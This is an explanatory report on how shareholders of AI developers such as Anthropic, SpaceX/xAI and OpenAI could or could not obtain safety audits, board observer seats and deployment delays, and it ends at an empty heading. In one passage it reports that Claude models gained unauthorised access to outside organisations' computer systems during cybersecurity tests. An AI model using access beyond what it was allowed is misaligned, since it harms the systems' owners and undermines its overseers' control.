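# Investor access to safety audits, board observer seats and deployment delays at AI companies

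## Who owns the AI companies and what their shareholders can do

Most of the companies that build the largest AI models are now listed on a stock exchange. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon listed long ago. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives 12 June as SpaceX's first day of trading. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO) and has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private.

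The buyers of these shares range from individuals to pension funds and index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list. By the companies' own account, their products could do great harm. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned prospective buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Whether shareholders can influence that risk depends on three powers they might obtain: to see or commission an independent safety audit, to place an observer on the board, and to delay the release of a model.

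### Audits, observers and delays

A safety audit, or safety review, is an examination of a company's safety claims, systems and practices by people who are independent of the company and have access to information it does not publish. Developers already publish system cards with new models, which describe the tests the company ran, the results and the safeguards it added. But the company writes its own system card and chooses what to include, even when it reports the work of outside testers. An auditor could compare the card with the underlying records to check, for instance, whether the company left out any tests it ran. A safety audit also differs from the yearly audit of a listed company's accounts, in which an accounting firm checks the financial statements and has no reason to examine a model's behaviour. Shareholders might ask to read an existing safety audit or ask the company to commission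 a new one, and a company could grant either request but show them only a summary.

A board observer attends board meetings and receives the board's papers, under a contract or a resolution, but cannot vote. Directors can vote, and shareholders can sue them if they breach their legal duties. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and also observes the board of the commercial company. The foundation controls the company, so his observer seat is not evidence that an outside investor could get one.

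A deployment delay is a decision to postpone, restrict or withhold the release of a model that is otherwise ready. A company that offers a model only to a few vetted customers has delayed it for everybody else. A pause in training is a much larger step, because it stops work on an unfinished model and can hold up whatever the company meant to build on it. While a company delays a release, it can train the successor at full speed, and its own staff can keep using the delayed model.

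### What comes with a share

A share of common stock is a claim on whatever profit remains after the company has paid everyone else. The holder collects through dividends, if the board declares any, or by selling the share. Most shares also let the holder vote in director elections and on some major decisions, such as mergers. Shareholders can propose resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting, in the United States usually under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Most of these resolutions are precatory, meaning they ask the board to act but do not bind it, even if they pass.

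The law also gives shareholders some rights to information and some rights to sue. A listed company must publish regular financial reports, which everybody sees at the same time. In Delaware, where most of the AI companies are incorporated, a shareholder with a proper purpose can demand to inspect certain company documents (a books-and-records demand). A shareholder can also bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Any damages go to the company.

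A company can narrow these rights through its bylaws and its choice of the state where it incorporates. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026) objected to SpaceX's plan to let shareholders bring a derivative suit only if they held at least 3% of the company. SpaceX went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026), so a 3% stake would have cost about $53 billion.

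None of these rights lets a shareholder manage the company. The board of directors is responsible for that, and it appoints the chief executive and leaves the daily work to the executives. (SpaceX is an exception here as well. Only holders of Musk's class of shares can remove him as chief executive, which the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.) Releasing a model is a management decision. At OpenAI the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker reports, although a safety committee can overrule a decision to release. The position at Anthropic is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for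 such decisions to go to the board. Shareholders who want a delay therefore have to act through the directors, by electing, persuading or suing them.

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. They must inform themselves before they decide (care) and put the company's interest before their own (loyalty). Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and without a conflict of interest. This deference protects a board that holds back a profitable model because it fears an accident, and generally also one that releases the model after considering the same risk.

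Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a duty beyond profit. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose, which is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". PBC status gives directors room to choose safety over profit, but it does much less to compel them to, because the statute does not set how much weight each interest gets. In Delaware, only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

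### What private investors get by contract

Before a company goes public, it raises money from a few investors who can negotiate terms. A venture capital fund that leads a financing round commonly gets regular financial reports, the right to inspect the company's books, a board or observer seat, and a veto over a few decisions, such as a sale of the company. An investor with enough bargaining power could also ask for safety reports. Most of these rights end when the company goes public. Investors who later buy shares on an exchange get only the rights that the company's charter, the statute and the exchange's rules give to all shares of that class.

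A company's board can keep ties to its venture investors after it goes public. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, whose funds hold Anthropic shares, sits on Anthropic's board. However, a large investment does not guarantee influence. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of stock privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. They paid the same $83 a share as the public but received a class of stock with no vote except where the law requires one.

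Public shareholders can also sell, and the threat of selling gives them some influence because a falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money or pay staff in stock. The threat is weaker when investors have no choice about holding the shares. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, points to a Nasdaq rule that lets a very large new company join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of the previous three months. Funds that track the index must then buy the shares, whatever they think of how the company is run. Whitehead argues that this weakens the bargaining position of fund managers who would have held out for better terms.

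### Who has the votes

In the simplest arrangement, every share has one vote, so whoever owns most of the company controls it. Many technology companies issue two or more classes of stock instead, so that the founders can sell most of the company and keep most of the votes. According to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

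The Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage the pensions of millions of workers, has opposed unequal voting rights since 1985. It believes they damage a company's value over the longer term, and it wants them to expire within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. In Ritter's data, technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't settle the question, because they cover only three years and because the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on keeping control.

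Nasdaq treats a company as controlled when one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, and exempts it from some rules, including those requiring a majority of independent directors and independent pay and nominating committees. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company will rely on such exemptions. Anthropic, also a controlled company, expects to use only the nominating committee exemption, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and has a majority of independent directors.

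The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Company | Status | Incorporated in | PBC? | Who controls the votes | Votes left to other shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Listed | Delaware | No | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52% | About 48% |
| Microsoft | Listed | Washington | No | No controlling holder | Nearly all |
| Meta | Listed | Delaware | No | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% | About 40% |
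| Amazon | Listed | Delaware | No | No controlling holder; Jeff Bezos has a large minority stake | A large majority |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Listed | Texas | No | Elon Musk, about 82% | About 18% |
| Anthropic | Listed | Delaware | Yes | Seven co-founders, through one share with 50.1%; a trust elects most of the board | 49.9%, or about 39% without the founders' own shares |
| OpenAI | Private | Delaware | Yes | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director | None over who sits on the board |

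Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Musk's comes from the cover of the SpaceX prospectus, but the Council of Institutional Investors put it at 88.4%. Zuckerberg's comes from a press report by Benzinga. The figure for Page and Brin comes from a shareholder who asked Alphabet to adopt equal votes, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. In most rows, the last column is an upper limit for the public because it also includes staff and other insiders. Some investors have no vote. Alphabet (2026) invited only holders of its Class A and Class B shares to vote at its annual meeting, though its Class C shares also trade on the exchange.

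Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders holds another 1.6% of the votes through their own shares. Subtracting those votes from the 49.9% leaves about 39% for everyone else, including early investors and employees. Even the full 49.9% could not win a vote that the founders opposed. In its prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, the company told buyers that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

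The distribution of votes matters for audit access, observer seats and deployment delays. At Microsoft and Amazon, outside shareholders who agreed among themselves could pass a resolution on safety audits over the board's objection, or replace the directors who ignored it. At Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, they would also need the founders' votes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not its founders, chooses most of its board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

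ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported on 8 June that OpenAI had confidentially filed preliminary papers with the SEC, the first formal step towards a listing. A confidential filing lets the regulator's staff review a draft prospectus before investors see it, so the public did not learn from the filing what rights OpenAI's shares would carry. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said that the company had put off the offering to address safety concerns, according to Business Today. He was describing a delay to the share sale rather than to the release of a model. In December a Wall Street Journal story, carried as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), reported that OpenAI was short of its revenue targets and hoped to list in 2027. The foundation controls OpenAI through its separate right to appoint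 and remove the directors; its 26% stake alone would not give it a majority of the votes in an ordinary company.

Views on who should hold the three powers fall roughly into three camps. Some people would give them to shareholders, who lose money when a company causes a disaster and can put pressure on its directors. Others would keep release decisions with directors, founders or trustees whom shareholders cannot remove, because they expect investors to use any say over releases to speed them up. A third group would leave the powers to public authorities and independent auditors, because most of the people an AI system could harm own no shares in the company that built it.

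## The case for giving shareholders safety powers

Much of the case for a shareholder role in AI safety comes from public pension funds and the groups that advise them. They argue that a disaster at an AI developer would cost its owners dearly, and that a pension fund that buys the whole market will be one of those owners whatever it thinks of the company. The fund also owns shares in other businesses that a disaster could damage. If governments are slow to supervise the developers, the owners therefore have a reason to do it themselves. During 2026, funds and campaigners put versions of this argument to Anthropic and SpaceX, but they mostly asked for disclosure, voting rights or a later share sale, and seldom for a say over the models.

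### What investors asked for in 2026

On 14 October, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA*, he asked Anthropic to suspend its IPO until it had dealt with the problems it had itself raised about safety, governance and the pace of development. Levine oversees pension funds that pay benefits to more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow its work on the most advanced models, and Levine replied that prudence should also apply to "the timing of an IPO", as quoted by Daily Sabah.

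Levine's request concerned the sale of shares, so Anthropic could have postponed the listing and still released every model on schedule. A pause would have helped the funds in a different way, because investors have the most bargaining power while a company still needs buyers and can still rewrite its charter. Levine repeated his warning in early November, and by then he also objected to weak shareholder rights, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* reports.

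Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the October letter, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. On 16 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) cited a post on X saying that the company had since opened a line of communication with Levine, but reported no outcome. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-level access to assess the risks of its models. This may not have been a concession to Levine, despite the timing. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) describes the access as a first step in carrying out an earlier commitment, and Amodei had proposed outside auditors in September. The IPO went ahead five weeks after the letter.

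In November six state financial officers put three questions to Anthropic and asked it to estimate the effect of delays of 6, 12 and 24 months. They wanted the company to explain how its warnings of catastrophe fitted with its plan to go public, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). This Chinese account counts five states behind the request. The officers were asking for disclosure, which would have given investors a rough idea of what caution would cost but left the company to decide whether to wait. Anthropic listed on the planned date.

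SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, urged Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the IPO. On 10 November it also wrote to prospective investors urging caution. Banks and large buyers can slow an offering by refusing to take part. But an investor who refuses has no vote at the company afterwards, so this kind of pressure works only once.

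The most detailed complaint about safety came in a letter that campaigners sent to investors before SpaceX listed in June. Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, wrote it with other groups, including the Midas Project and Encode AI, which publicised it. WIRED reports that the groups warned of "unpriced risks" at xAI. Their examples included thousands of sexualised images of women and children that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated, which led at least 37 attorneys general to write to the company. They also cited a Washington Post report that xAI had two or three people working on safety in January.

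The campaigners wanted SpaceX to disclose, among other things, whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, since it had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted a published safety and governance plan. Such a plan is also disclosure, because the company writes it and nobody outside has to check it. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED.

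The pension funds' own letters to SpaceX dealt with control of the company. In May, Levine, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli and Marcie Frost, the head of the Californian pension fund CalPERS, objected to the governance structure SpaceX reportedly planned. They called it the most management-friendly structure ever brought to American public markets at that scale, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). Thirteen state financial and investment officers then joined the Council of Institutional Investors in a second letter about SpaceX's share classes, limited shareholder rights and board independence. The Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026) announced the letter on 11 June, the day before trading began.

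These complaints matter for safety because shareholders can do little to enforce their other requests without votes or access to a court. Kyle Seeley, head of stewardship at New York State's pension fund, made a similar point in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026), saying that avoiding Texas would address many of the concerns about Anthropic's and OpenAI's upcoming offerings.

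### Losses that investors cannot easily avoid

Levine warned that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could sharply lower Anthropic's share price. Customers might leave, victims might sue, and a regulator might shut a product down. Shareholders at that point would lose money because of decisions that other people made. *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a commentary in Singapore's Business Times, says that the buyer of a share "gets a paragraph of risk factors", while a lender, who owns no part of the company, negotiates reporting duties and vetoes.

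The argument from losses succeeds only if investors lack information they need to price the shares correctly. If they know the risks, they can offer less, and the lower price compensates them. The New York University finance professor Aswath Damodaran, for example, called Anthropic's control structure "deviously self-serving" and wanted a "much larger discount" for it. Anthropic also spent more than 90 pages of its prospectus on risks, and analysts who spoke to The Straits Times for *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* welcomed the openness. A safety audit might still supply missing information, because an investor would learn more from a finding that a particular safeguard fails than from a general warning that safeguards can fail.

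The argument also assumes that the harm from a disaster would mainly be a loss in the company's value. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If an accident caused damage equal to ten times the company's value, they would lose their stake and other people would bear the rest. Shareholders therefore have a good financial reason to prevent accidents that would badly hurt the company, but that reason is too weak when the damage could be far greater than the company's value.

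Being compensated through the share price matters less to an investor who has to buy at whatever price the market sets. Before the listing, New York City's funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic, held through private equity, or roughly $2 in every $100,000 they manage. But they also track the Russell 3000, an index of most large and medium-sized American companies. A spokesperson for Levine said the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index. According to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO*, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October that millions of Americans with retirement money in index funds would also quickly become shareholders.

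Officials with other worries have used this argument too. In May, Montana's attorney general and nine colleagues told the SEC that state pensions would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI after a listing, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were concerned about Sam Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

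A pension fund's trustees can choose another index or tell their manager to leave one company out, so the fund is not strictly forced to hold any company. Either choice would mean higher fees and returns that drift from the market's. Leaving out one of the largest companies also becomes riskier as more of the market's value sits in a few of them. In *State Officials’ Letter to Asset Managers*, Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote that the 100 largest companies make up more than 70% of American market value and called such holdings "structurally inescapable" for many institutions. The letter was signed by 17 financial officers, including Levine's predecessor, and addressed to Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock. They concluded that an owner who cannot leave has a duty to engage with the company.

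Not every state treasurer agrees. The officers were answering a letter from the State Financial Officers Foundation, which by their account wanted asset managers to take a passive approach. Brooke Lierman, Maryland's comptroller, called the foundation's view of fiduciary duty "fundamentally flawed and dangerous" (Comptroller of Maryland, 2025). So the case for shareholder powers also depends on a disputed view of what a pension fund owes its members.

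### The universal owner

A universal owner is an investor that holds a slice of nearly every company. When one company profits by harming the others, a universal owner gains on that company but loses on its other holdings. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by Makinde and Lee for the Canadian investor association SHARE, separates AI risks that hurt a single company, such as legal settlements, from those that affect many sectors, such as job losses or who controls the technology. An ordinary shareholder has a financial reason to care about the first kind, but a universal owner has a financial reason to care about both.

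A hypothetical example shows how much this can change an investor's interests. Suppose that releasing a model would raise its developer's value by 10%, but with a 2% chance of an accident that would wipe out the developer and take 20% off the value of every other company. An investor who held only the developer's shares would expect to gain about 8% and want the release. A fund with 2% of its assets in the developer would expect to gain 0.16% of its total assets from that holding but lose 0.39% from the rest. The fund should want the developer to wait if waiting makes the accident less likely.

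The universal owner also holds shares in the developer's rivals. A developer may fear losing customers to a competitor if it delays, but a fund that owns both companies loses much less when customers switch, and it could ask every developer for the same precautions. The universal-owner argument is therefore stronger than the simple argument from losses, both because it covers harm outside the company and because owning rivals weakens the motive to race.

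But if the release in the example also made other companies 1% more valuable when no accident happened, the fund would expect to gain overall. Levine's own report, the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future*, describes pension funds with money at "every level of the AI economic stack", so a slowdown would lose them money on chip makers and data centres as well as on developers. It also warns of job losses, cyberattacks and AI "going rogue". A universal owner has a reason to want caution only where the harm a delay would prevent is larger than the benefit it would postpone, and an investor needs good safety information to judge this. Some harms, such as mass surveillance, may never affect share prices.

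Company law also presents a difficulty, because directors' fiduciary duty does not require them to sacrifice company profits to protect a pension fund's other investments. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors more room to act on the universal owner's concern, but only for the public's sake, not the fund's.

### Investors as a check on management

Supporters also point to gaps in government regulation. Makinde and Lee found that national safeguards were still "relatively superficial" as of December 2025, partly because the technology was changing faster than the rules. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, adds a political explanation in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* The Trump administration has rejected strict mandatory testing, and voters have not united behind it, in part because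 safety failures have not harmed them directly. She expects investors to become a powerful constituency for better safety practices once voters' pensions depend on the share prices of AI companies.

Shareholders have some experience pressing companies about AI. Makinde and Lee count about 55 AI-related proposals at companies in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025, mostly on human rights, misinformation, disclosure and the environment. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked Disney and Comcast for transparency reports on how they used AI, and withdrew its proposals after reaching agreements with them. Asking a developer for an independent examination of an unreleased model is much more intrusive, and the developer would have more reason to refuse.

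Investors can fill the gap only if the law lets them press their case. In December 2025, 17 state fiscal officers told the SEC that its recent actions restricted shareholders' ability to raise concerns about governance and risk, according to the Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Fiscal Officers Warning Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). If they are right, the federal government is limiting shareholders' ability to press developers while declining to regulate those developers itself. Makinde and Lee also name unequal voting rights as a significant barrier.

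Zhang's own proposal would rely less on winning votes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting and requires many listed companies to have an independent auditor check them. Zhang would apply similar rules to an AI developer's most important safety controls. The company would oversee those controls continuously, outside auditors would assess them regularly, and regulators would investigate any material weakness. Investors would get better information about the risks, and managers would have a stronger incentive to fix faults before the auditors found them.

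Zhang gives a good example of why controls matter. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Investigations traced them to miscommunication between Anthropic and its evaluation partner and to badly configured test environments. An auditor checking who was responsible for securing the tests might have caught such faults without understanding how the model works. Zhang also notes that Claude now writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code and helps with safety audits, which makes human supervision of it a central business risk.

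The comparison with accounting is weaker for the models themselves. Accountants can test financial controls against agreed rules for correct accounts, but AI safety has few such rules. Guidelight set out to write uniform benchmarks because developers lacked them. A company could follow its own procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the procedures set the wrong limit. There may also be too few qualified auditors. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to invest $1 billion over five years in expanding independent assessment, which suggests they expect demand to exceed supply.

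Zhang's plan would give shareholders audit findings, but no seat in the boardroom and no power over releases. Making the audits compulsory would take a new law or new SEC rules, so the plan depends on a government that, by her own account, has so far refused to mandate safety testing.

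## The case for keeping release decisions away from shareholders

People who want to keep shareholders out of release decisions give two main reasons. Some expect shareholders to push for models to be released too early, and want to shield the company from that pressure. Others take the ordinary view in company law that directors should manage a company because they know more about it than its shareholders do and owe it legal duties. Anthropic relies on both arguments. Its directors oversee the company, and an independent trust and the founders choose the directors.

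### Why shareholders might want speed

A delay costs shareholders money straight away. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, holding it back for three months would have cost about $1.7 billion in sales. Shareholders would notice the missing revenue in the next quarterly report, but they could not see an accident that the delay had prevented.

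Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, expects Anthropic's IPO to affect how the company behaves. He says in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if safety decisions hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to press the company.

PBC status solves only part of this problem. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it does not make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to favour the public's interests. Shareholders in an ordinary PBC still elect the board, so they could vote out a director who kept holding back profitable models. Anthropic responded by letting people with no money at stake choose most of the directors.

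OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, when it makes decisions about safety and security, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). Such a rule is useful only if somebody will enforce it, and at OpenAI that depends largely on the foundation that appoints the board.

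Shareholders can also affect safety by selling the whole company, because the buyer of an AI developer gets to decide on all its later releases. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. PBC directors have more freedom to refuse. CNA reports that a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that they need not get the highest reasonable price when the company is for sale.

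Some evidence suggests that insulation from shareholders helps. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. In June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, and kept the original for selected partners. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay Mythos for several months. He added that they "felt they were leading the pack" at the time, and a company in the lead loses fewer customers by waiting. Anthropic was also still private, so the episode is weak evidence of how the structure would hold up against public shareholders.

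Meta is a counterexample, because some of its shareholders wanted more caution than its insulated management did. For years the company resisted activist shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and they could not win without Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Insulation makes a company safer only if the people it protects are more careful than the shareholders would be.

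Keeping release decisions away from shareholders also doesn't remove pressure from competitors or creditors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. He also concludes that it will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. According to a Wall Street Journal report he quotes, Anthropic has committed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of those contracts. It has to earn the money to pay for them regardless of who controls the votes.

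### The ordinary view of directors

Directors have more information than shareholders, which is one reason to leave management to them. They can read confidential test results for an unreleased model and question the staff who ran the tests. Shareholders see what the company publishes, and some results are unsafe to publish because they would help attackers. Timing matters as well, since a developer may release several models between two annual meetings.

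Directors also have duties that most shareholders lack. An ordinary shareholder can usually vote out of self-interest, so an investor with a larger stake in a rival could vote to delay a model to help the rival. A director who did that would breach the duty of loyalty. The law also protects careful directors, even when shareholders dislike the result. CNA reports that Anthropic has warned that its board might not resolve conflicts between investors and the public in shareholders' favour.

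This view doesn't assume that shareholders are reckless, since it would stop a pension fund from ordering a delay as well as a hedge fund from ordering a release. But it normally lets shareholders remedy bad management by electing a different board. Insulating the board from shareholders removes that remedy, so the ordinary view supports leaving release decisions to directors but not stopping shareholders from choosing those directors. A company that wants to do both needs another way to discipline its board, and at Anthropic this is the trust's job.

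### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's capital structure, which the company describes as "novel", separates the right to a share of the profits from the right to vote, and divides the votes by subject.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, early investors, staff and founders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
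| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |

Google holds Class N shares, which have no vote. When a holder sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A, the stock that trades on the Nasdaq, and the buyer can vote them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which will hold Class N and therefore not vote. He adds that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

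Founder LLC holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. That percentage stays the same however many Class A shares Anthropic issues later, so the company can raise more money without weakening the founders' control.

Each founder who remains a member has one vote on how to use the 50.1% share. Any four of the seven can direct all of it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this rule would mainly matter if one founder abstained or left and the other six split evenly.

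### A vote on a safety resolution

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic commission an independent safety audit before each major release, and every Class A shareholder except the founders votes for it. Of every 1,000 general votes, the founders' special share has 501 and the Class A shares have 499. Based on holdings reported by Financial Express, each of the seven founders has about 16 of those 499 Class A votes. Those add up to about 112, leaving about 387 votes for the proposal.

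| What the founders do | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven oppose it | 387 | 613 | Fails |
| Four oppose it and three support it | 435 | 565 | Fails |
| Three oppose it, three support it and one abstains | About 886 | About 98 | Passes |

If all seven founders oppose the resolution, it gets less than 39% of the vote even if every other shareholder supports it. Three dissenting founders add only their own Class A votes, because the other four direct the whole special share. In the last case, the special share follows the other votes, which are about 90% in favour. Anthropic's warning that public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote is true whenever at least four founders agree.

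Most shareholder proposals are advisory, so the board could ignore even a successful one. Shareholders who lost the vote could not replace Anthropic's board either, since the trust picks most of the directors and the founders' shares determine who gets the other seats. The directors, however, could order the audit themselves the day after the proposal failed. An investor who wants an audit would do better to persuade the trustees or the directors than to collect votes.

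### How the trust works, and how it could end

The trust has up to five trustees, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The trust can elect four of the company's seven directors, and NPR reports that the founders effectively control the other three seats. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, the trust had elected one of five directors in late 2023. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates the trust's board majority to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan now sits on the board's safety and risk committee.

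Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove four of the seven directors, and Mowshowitz calls one of those four seats "trickier" than the others. Four is the smallest possible majority, so if the trust needs someone else's consent to fill even one of its seats, it can be sure of only three directors, and the founders could have as many.

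The trust's power is also indirect. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and must act through the board. To stop a release, the trustees would have to convince the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who agreed. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Such a body might choose competent directors and still not notice a dangerous model.

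The rules for overriding the trust have changed since its creation. Its outside lawyers described an earlier version in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders' interests. The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (ailabwatch) notes that one route in an older charter needed 85% of the general votes, although the site's author was not sure that this was the supermajority Anthropic had described in public.

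Since the listing, ending the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Any one founder can therefore keep the trust in place, whereas it takes four to defeat an ordinary shareholder proposal. The old failsafe was meant for investors, but under the new one outside shareholders cannot end the trust unless every founder agrees.

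Anthropic also provided for the possibility that the trust's special Class T stock would disappear or pass to another holder. It said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. As at any public benefit corporation, though, the directors would decide how much weight to give the public's interests.

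### When the founders leave

The founders' special share has no expiry date, but it and the employees' Class E shares end once most of the founders have gone. Until then, each founder's departure leaves fewer people directing the same 50.1%. If only five were left, three of them could decide every general vote.

Public shareholders would gain a good deal when the share ended, because Class A would then carry all the general votes. The audit resolution above would pass with at least 78% of the vote even if the founders still voted their own shares against it. However, KSL reports that the board would at the same time divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election at each annual meeting. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director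 annually.

The trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he expects this to happen well after the period when Anthropic thinks the most important decisions about AI will be made. If he is right, the founders will have more say over those decisions than the trustees.

### The Ben & Jerry's objection

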